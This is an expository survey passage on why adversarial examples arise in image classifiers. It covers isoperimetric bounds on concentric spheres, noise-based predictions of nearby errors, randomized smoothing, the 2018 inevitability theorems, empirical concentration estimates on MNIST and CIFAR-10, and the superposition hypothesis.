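The main theorem applies to any classifier on this task, whatever its architecture. If the classifier misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the theorem limits how far a point on that sphere can be, on average, from the nearest error.

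Errors covering a given share of the sphere would be farthest from the other points if they formed a single cap around one pole. This follows from an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how little a set of a given size can grow when every point within some distance of it is added. A cap grows the least, so it leaves the largest share of the sphere far from any error.

The next step is to find where the cap's edge lies. Call the direction of the pole x₁. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/n, and in high dimensions x₁ is nearly normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. Almost all of the sphere is therefore close to the equator, where x₁ = 0. A cap that contains a share μ of the sphere has to begin at height Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Since a typical point is near the equator, its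 distance to the cap is about the same as that height:

mean distance to the nearest error ≤ about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n.

For n = 500, this gives 2.33/22.4 ≈ 0.10 at an error rate of 1% and 3.09/22.4 ≈ 0.14 at 0.1%. A cap covering 1% of the surface starts at a latitude of about 6° in 500 dimensions, compared with about 79° on an ordinary globe. This is an example of concentration of measure, the tendency for almost all the probability in a high-dimensional distribution to lie close to any set that is not too small.

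The distance limit grows slowly as errors become rarer. To double it from 0.10 to 0.21, a classifier would have to cut its error rate from 1% to less than two in a million.

Gilmer and colleagues compared the formula with 60 trained models. They trained the quadratic network, the two-layer ReLU network and an eight-layer ReLU network with 29 million parameters on five amounts of data each, four times per combination. At various points in training, they estimated each model's error rate from a million samples and its mean distance to the nearest error from attacks on 100 points. All the models stayed close to the theoretical curve as long as they made enough errors to measure. A few appeared slightly above it, probably because the attack doesn't always find the nearest error.

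The theorem sets only a maximum distance, however, and it does not fully explain how close the first ReLU network's errors are. That network made no errors on 10 million inner points, which suggests an error rate below about 3 in 10 million. At rates that low, the theorem allows the nearest errors to be 0.22 away or farther on average, but the attack found them at 0.18.

The theorem does not apply to a classifier with no errors, as the quadratic network appeared to be when trained on unlimited data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another way to avoid adversarial examples, which needs only a modest amount of data. In high dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 (√2) apart, while two on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart. The method links every pair of points closer than a threshold slightly above 1.41. The inner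 points then form one fully connected group and the outer points have no links, even after small perturbations. The spheres therefore do not make adversarial examples inevitable. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) separates results like the theorem, which start from ordinary test error, from bounds that also apply to classifiers with no test error.

### Why random noise misses nearby errors

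Random noise rarely hits an error, even though one lies so close to almost every point, because, as in the linear explanation, only about 1/√n of the noise's length points towards the boundary. To cross a flat boundary at distance d, random noise therefore needs a length of about d√n. The factor √n is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for an ImageNet one.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this for linear classifiers and for boundaries that curve gently enough, and found that the estimate was accurate for deep networks. If an attacker can choose the best perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace, the factor falls to √(n/m), so an attacker who controls 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times the minimum. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) extends the analysis to other kinds of random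 noise.

For noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ around an image, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved that the chance of crossing a flat boundary at distance ε is at most

½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For a CIFAR-10 image and noise ten times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation, this is about one in ten million. To test the idea, they trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and attacked the test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each image for which the attack had succeeded. At least one random perturbation changed the label of 2.6% of these images at five times the length of the adversarial perturbation, and of 41% at ten times the length. On ImageNet, the figure was 2.5% for one network and 1.4% for another.

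Most individual random perturbations therefore fail, as the theory predicts. But if each had a one-in-ten-million chance of success, 2,000 attempts per image should have changed the labels of only about 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 images. Either the attack missed much closer parts of the boundary, which is plausible because it searched along a single gradient direction, or the boundary is not flat at this scale.

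### Errors in noise and adversarial examples

The same geometry gives a way to predict adversarial examples in real images. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, began with Gaussian noise, which adds an independent normal random number with standard deviation σ to every pixel. Noise of this kind moves an image towards a flat boundary by a normally distributed amount, also with standard deviation σ. If the boundary is at distance d, the share of noisy copies that cross it is μ = Φ(−d/σ), which rearranges to

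d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.1. The noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.54, but by the formula, the nearest error is 0.23 from the image, more than 20 times closer. If the boundary is flat, the occasional errors people expect under heavy noise are therefore enough to imply an adversarial example.

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, whose boundaries are not flat. Some had been trained on noisy images and one had been trained adversarially. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then used a gradient attack to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. Ford and colleagues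 concluded that adversarial examples are about as close as the networks' performance in noise would suggest, so explaining them does not require strangely shaped boundaries.

They also applied an isoperimetric inequality to real images, which is possible because the noise distribution is known exactly, even though the image distribution is not. For any classifier with an error rate μ (below one half) on noisy copies of an image, at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The networks they measured were already close to this limit. But the theorem applies to noisy images, and adversarial examples normally start from clean ones, for which the link between the error rate in noise and the distance to the nearest error is an empirical finding.

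*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) used the formula for the opposite purpose, to guarantee robustness. Its smoothed classifier gives an image the label that a base network assigns most often to noisy copies of that image. With two classes, if the network assigns that label to at least a share p of the copies, no perturbation shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the result. On ImageNet, this guaranteed correct labels for 49% of test images under any perturbation with ℓ2 norm below 0.5. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the base network can still have adversarial examples much closer to the image.

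As the close link between errors in noise and adversarial examples suggests, training against one can help with the other, but adversarial training helps against noise much more than noise training helps against attacks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 229 models on seven datasets and found that adversarial training generally improved robustness to random perturbations, while methods aimed at random perturbations did not match it against attacks. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020), training an ImageNet network on Gaussian noise raised its accuracy under a small max-norm attack from 18.1% to 28.1%, compared with 58.5% for adversarial training. Sutton and colleagues found that noise training on CIFAR-10 had no significant benefit and greatly reduced accuracy.

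The formula may explain much of this asymmetry. A flat boundary has to move only 60% farther away, from 2.33σ to 3.72σ, to cut the error rate in noise a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%.

The link is also weaker for other kinds of image damage. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training cut accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% on CIFAR-10 images with severely reduced contrast. One explanation, from *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), is that both noise training and adversarial training make networks less sensitive to fine, rapidly varying patterns but more sensitive to the broadest ones. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, tested a wider set of changes, including blur and rotation, and concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent. That conclusion seems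 too strong for Gaussian noise but may be right for changes such as rotation, which do not resemble random movement in every direction.

### Where MNIST differs from the spheres

Gilmer and colleagues checked whether a version of their theorem could hold for handwritten digits. They searched among half-spaces (everything on one side of a flat boundary) for an error set that contained about 1% of MNIST but was as far as possible from the average digit. The set did not have to match the errors of any real classifier, since a theorem about all classifiers has to cover every set of that size.

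| Error set on MNIST | Error rate | Mean ℓ2 distance to nearest error |
|---|---|---|
| Half-space along the direction of greatest variation | 1% | 6.59 |
| Adversarially trained network | 1.4% | 5.0 |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Half-space along a direction of little variation | 0.01% | 0.084 |

The first row shows that a 1% error rate on MNIST does not force errors to be closer to inputs than 6.59 on average. The ordinary network's errors were about five times closer. On the spheres, by contrast, trained networks' errors were almost as far away as their error rates allowed.

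Adversarial training gives further evidence of slack. Madry and colleagues' 2017 network, in the second row, had errors nearly four times as far away as the ordinary network's, although its error rate was no lower. Gilmer and colleagues warned that the true distance is probably somewhat below 5.0, because attacks can miss the nearest error. Ford and colleagues found that Madry's MNIST network was less accurate than an ordinary one under Gaussian noise (78.2% compared with 96.9% at σ = 0.3). It appears to resist small changes by rounding pixels towards black or white, which breaks the assumption of a nearly flat boundary.

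The spheres and the digits differ because a sphere varies equally in every direction, while most of the variation in MNIST lies along about 100 directions. On a sphere, all half-spaces with the same error rate are equally far from the average point. On MNIST, the distance depends heavily on which way the boundary faces. The last row of the table is an extreme case of the tilted boundary that Tanay and Griffin described. A small error rate therefore does not explain why an ordinary MNIST network's errors are as close as 1.3. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, also says that the sphere bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

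## Are adversarial examples inevitable? The 2018 theorems and whether image data meet their conditions

The concentric spheres theorem applies only to classifiers that make at least a few errors. In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved that for some kinds of data, every classifier, even one that labels all inputs correctly, has adversarial examples for most inputs. The main condition is that the data are spread widely enough through the space, and much of the later research examines whether images meet this condition.

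### A bound on every possible classifier

The proof uses the ε-expansion of a set, which consists of every point within ε of the set. By concentration of measure, the ε-expansion of half a high-dimensional sphere covers nearly all of the sphere, even when ε is small.

Suppose the data lie on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, and a classifier gives every point on the sphere one of several labels. Distances run along the surface. The proof has five steps:

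1. Choose a class c whose label covers at most half the sphere. At most one class can fail this test.
2. The other labels together cover at least half the sphere. By an isoperimetric inequality, their ε-expansion is at least as large as that of a half-sphere.
3. The expansion of a half-sphere misses at most √(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)ε²/2) of the sphere.
4. A point of class c is safe only if it has the right label and is more than ε from every other label. All the safe points are therefore in this small remainder.
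5. The class may put more of its probability in the remainder than a uniform distribution would, but only up to a limit. If V_c is the peak density of the class relative to uniform, its share in the remainder is at most V_c times the remainder's size.

The classifier therefore mislabels, or an attacker can change by a move of at most ε, at least this share of the class:

1 − V_c·√(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)ε²/2).

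With n = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and a uniform class (V_c = 1), the share is about 99.6%. It falls to about 58% at V_c = 100, and above a V_c of about 236 the theorem gives no guarantee. Dohmatob groups this theorem with results that depend on ordinary test error, but the proof starts from the regions with other labels, whether or not those labels are correct, and doesn't use errors.

Images lie in a cube, not on a sphere, if their pixel values run from 0 to 1. For the cube, Shafahi and colleagues proved that the vulnerable or mislabelled share under the ℓ2 norm is at least

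1 − U_c·exp(−2πε²)/(2πε),

where U_c is again the peak density relative to uniform. The formula does not contain n, but the cube's diagonal has length √n, so a fixed ε becomes relatively smaller as images grow. For a uniform class and ε = 1, the guarantee is 99.97%, whether the diagonal is 28 (MNIST) or 388 (ImageNet). Another version covers attacks that change a few pixel values by any amount. For a uniform class of CIFAR-10 size, changing 150 of the 3,072 values is enough for more than 99.8% of inputs.

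The cube result is weak for the max norm, which most experiments use. The formula is the same, but ε in the max norm is below 1, and usually far below it. At 8/255, the standard size for CIFAR-10, the result guarantees nothing, even for a class distributed uniformly over the cube. A tighter version helps somewhat when a class has only a small share of the cube, as at least one of 1,000 classes must. Shafahi and colleagues note that some sets expand almost as slowly as the formula allows, so a better proof would not improve the bound much.

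*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the spheres result to any distribution with concentration of measure, though the result still requires a classifier that makes some errors. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a smooth function turns d random numbers into an image. If the function stretches distances by at most a factor of L, and no class covers more than half the data, then more than 80% of images have an adversarial example within a distance of 2L. A typical image has length about L√d, so the change is relatively small when d is large. The paper also proves that two accurate classifiers share many of their adversarial perturbations, which may explain why adversarial examples transfer between models.

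Real networks are much less robust than the theorem allows. For CIFAR-10, it implied that an attacker could fool any classifier on a quarter of images with a change of at most 10% of an image's length. In practice, an estimated 0.02% was enough for a standard network and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. The bound would therefore allow a network about 50 times as robust as the adversarially trained one.

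Dohmatob's own bound, which extends one by Bhagoji and colleagues, depends on the distance between classes. It is calculated by pairing as much of one class as possible with points of the other class no more than ε away. An attacker can turn one member of a pair into the other, so any classifier must leave at least half of the paired data vulnerable or mislabelled. The bound is zero if the classes are more than ε apart. Image classes usually are, at the values of ε that fool networks, so the bound probably explains little about image networks.

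### The theorem also applies to people

Shafahi and colleagues count a nearby point as an adversarial example if the classifier's label for it differs from the correct label of the original, whether or not a person would still give it the original label. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) show that under this definition, even a classifier that is never wrong can have adversarial examples near every input. Suppose the inputs are strings of bits, and the correct label records whether a string has an odd number of ones. Flipping any bit changes the correct label, so every string has an "adversarial example" one flip away. Gourdeau and colleagues prefer to count only nearby points where the classifier is wrong.

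Human labelling is also a classifier, so the theorem applies to it. When ε is large, the guaranteed adversarial example may be a picture of something else. Shafahi and colleagues illustrate one of their results with ε = √n, the length of the cube's diagonal, which is enough to turn any image into any other.

When ε is small, this becomes an argument that photographs do not meet the conditions. The ImageNet attacks that Shafahi and colleagues use as illustrations have ε = 10, or about 2.6% of the diagonal, and are hard to see. If photographs met the conditions at that size, people would label most of them differently after some barely visible change, and people do not seem that easy to fool. Fawzi and colleagues similarly argue from their own theorem that if human vision is robust to small perturbations, natural images cannot come from a smooth model with very many dimensions.

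### Ways to escape the guarantee

The most important exception to the guarantee that Shafahi and colleagues list is a class with a high peak density, U_c, and it doesn't have to be very high. At ε = 0.5, a common ℓ2 perturbation size for CIFAR-10, the theorem guarantees nothing once U_c passes 15. A class spread evenly over a box that spans 99.9% of each pixel's range has a U_c of about 22. Such a class may well be vulnerable, but the theorem does not prove it.

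Real images are far denser than that, and if they lie exactly on a lower-dimensional manifold, U_c is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues reply that adding a little noise to every pixel thickens the manifold, so the theorem can be applied to the noisy images. This makes U_c finite but still enormous. For a single CIFAR-10 image with uniform noise of up to 8/255 on each value, the density is about 10^3,694 times that of the uniform distribution, and the theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 37, two-thirds of the cube's diagonal. A whole class is less dense than one image, but probably not by enough to bring ε down to the size of an invisible perturbation.

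Salvatore and colleagues found that networks confidently label noise-like regions of the cube as cats. A classifier could also answer "don't know" over most of the cube, including these regions. An attacker might then be unable to change an image's label from "cat" to "dog", but could still change it to "don't know".

Finally, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) proves that, for some distributions, an attacker can find adversarial examples in polynomial time, so a classifier can't rely on their being too hard to compute. For ordinary image networks, simple gradient attacks already find them quickly.

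### Image size or image content?

To separate the effect of dimension from that of the data, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST by replacing each pixel with a b×b block of identical pixels. They proved that the limit on robustness is the same at every size once ε is multiplied by b, the factor by which the enlargement increases ℓ2 distances.

Adversarially trained networks followed this rule. The perturbation they tolerated roughly doubled from 28×28 to 56×56 images, and doubled again at 112×112. Ordinary networks became much more vulnerable as the images grew, so their extra vulnerability comes from training and not from a fundamental limit. This fits the earlier 200×200 test, in which a linear classifier showed no such increase.

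Shafahi and colleagues then compared 56×56 MNIST (3,136 dimensions) with CIFAR-10 (3,072 dimensions). The CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attribute this to the data distribution. Neighbouring pixels in MNIST are highly correlated, which packs the digits into a small region, while CIFAR-10 images are more varied and spread out.

The comparison shows that dimension alone cannot explain the difference. It is weaker evidence that density is the cause, because nobody measured U_c for either dataset and the two differ in other ways. CIFAR-10 is harder to classify, and MNIST digits are nearly black and white, so a small change to a pixel matters less.

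Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the question of inevitability is "ill-posed". Every classification problem has some limit on robustness, but the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how one measures perturbations. They suspect that the limit for complex images may be much stricter than people intuitively expect.

### Measuring the limit on real images

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues tried to estimate the limit from data in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019). They looked for the set that grows least under ε-expansion among all sets that contain at least 5% of the images. Every classifier with a 5% error rate is vulnerable if even that set expands to reach most images. But if the set barely grows, a classifier that made errors only there would be robust.

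They could not search all sets, so for the max norm they covered dense clusters of training images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error set. They then used separate test images to measure how much this set expanded. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓ_p-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched among half-spaces instead, starting from the directions in which the images vary most. On artificial Gaussian data, where the true minimum after expansion is 84.13%, their method gave 84.18%, while the box method found no set that expanded to less than 100%.

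| Dataset and max-norm ε | Images in the error set | After expansion, boxes (2019) | After expansion, half-spaces (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | about 1.2% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 5–6% | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5–6% | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5–6% | 28.8% | 7.3% |

The half-space result for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 means that concentration of measure does not rule out a classifier with about 5% ordinary error and 93.7% robust accuracy. Apart from sampling error, the true limit on robust accuracy is at least this high, because a better search might find a set that grows less.

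The improvement also cast doubt on one of the 2019 conclusions. Mahloujifar and colleagues had matched their error sets to the ordinary error rates of Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, they estimated that an attacker must succeed on at least 29% of images, while the attacker's success rate against the actual network was 53%. On MNIST, the figures were 8.3% and 10.7%, so the network looked close to the best possible. The half-space estimate of 1.8% suggests that the MNIST network was not close to that limit.

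However, these estimates ignore the labels. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, give the example of two Gaussian clusters, one per class. The set that grows least is at the far end of one cluster, where any sensible classifier would be right. Real classifiers tend to make errors on ambiguous inputs near the other class. Prescott and colleagues also acknowledge that a classifier with their ideal error set may be impossible to learn.

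To get a more realistic limit, Zhang and Evans used labels from several people for each CIFAR-10 test image. They scored ambiguity from 0, where everyone agrees with the official label, to 2, where everyone agrees on a different one. The images that leading robust networks misclassified had average scores between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for all test images. When they restricted the estimate to error sets averaging at least 0.17, the limit at 8/255 fell from 90% to about 82% for classifiers with 8% ordinary error.

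The best network in their comparison, from the public leaderboard RobustBench, had a robust accuracy of 66%. That figure dates from 2021, and newer networks may have come closer to the 82% limit. If so, this would confirm that the data left room for improvement. The limit also depends partly on current methods, because the ambiguity threshold comes from the errors of existing networks.

### Concentrated data can allow robust classifiers

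"Concentration" has two nearly opposite meanings in this debate. Concentration of measure favours the attacker, whereas data concentrated on small regions can leave wide gaps between classes, which favours the defender.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a very small volume. If a classifier in n dimensions resists ℓ2 perturbations of size ε on all but a share δ of the data, then at least one class must have 1 − δ of its probability in a set whose volume is at most a constant times exp(−nε). This is because a high-dimensional region loses nearly all its volume when its edges move inwards. In 3,072 dimensions, shrinking a ball's radius by 10% leaves about 10⁻¹⁴¹ of its volume. Points that resist the perturbations must lie at least ε inside the edge of their class's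 region, so they have to fit into a similarly small remainder.

Two classes could occupy the same small set, so Pal and colleagues also require the classes to be separated, with at most a share γ of each class within 2ε of the sets that hold the other classes. Under these conditions, there is a classifier that fails on at most δ + γ of the data.

In one of their examples, the first class surrounds a fixed point on the sphere, with distances from that point spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The second class is uniform over the rest of the sphere. The sphere theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee here because the first class has infinite peak density. With a flat boundary around the first class, an attack of size 0.01 in high dimensions can succeed on only about 10% of the first class and almost none of the second.

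This doesn't contradict the 2018 theorems, which require spread-out data. It also doesn't show that photographs meet the separation condition or that training would find the robust classifier. Pal and colleagues infer that natural images are probably concentrated, mainly because people classify them robustly. The half-space measurements support the same conclusion.

### Superposition as a possible cause

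If image data do not make adversarial examples inevitable, the vulnerability must come from how networks learn or how they represent what they have learned. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that the cause is a form of representation called superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. They define a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations.

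The features cannot then all be at right angles, so activating one also activates others slightly. This usually does little harm, because few features are active at once and the network can learn to ignore weak signals. An attacker can exploit the overlaps by activating many features a little. If feature i has overlap oᵢ with a target feature and the attacker activates it by δᵢ, the target receives δ₁o₁ + δ₂o₂ + …, which can be large even if every term is small. This is the same kind of sum as in the linear explanation, but it also suggests that the slopes come from overlaps between features.

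Gorton and Lewis's first evidence comes from toy models that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. These models store more features when each is rarely present. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models, varying how often features appeared from always to 10% of the time, and attacked them with ℓ2 perturbations of 10% of the average input length. Vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per dimension, though it dipped when the models arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension, but the resulting models were often more robust than expected from that number, so how the features overlap seems to matter too.

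For real networks, they used versions of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to four levels of robustness. Nobody can count the features in such a network directly, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations from a few features at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for more robust networks, which they interpret as less superposition.

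In the last stage, a multi-step attack also raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, but a one-step attack raised it only to 128. A correction in September 2025 fixed a plotting error that had exaggerated the difference between clean and attacked images.

In the toy models, the experimenters could change either superposition or robustness, and each affected the other. In ResNet18, as they acknowledge, they could study only how robustness affects a proxy for superposition, which was how well the activations could be reconstructed. Adversarial training may improve reconstruction for a reason they did not think of, by making a network ignore fragile patterns and so leaving simpler activations. The robustness would then come from dropping those patterns rather than from reducing superposition, and this explanation is closer to the features account.

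Superposition is also not necessary for adversarial examples, since the linear classifier in the 2013 experiments had them despite having no hidden layer to store overlapping features.
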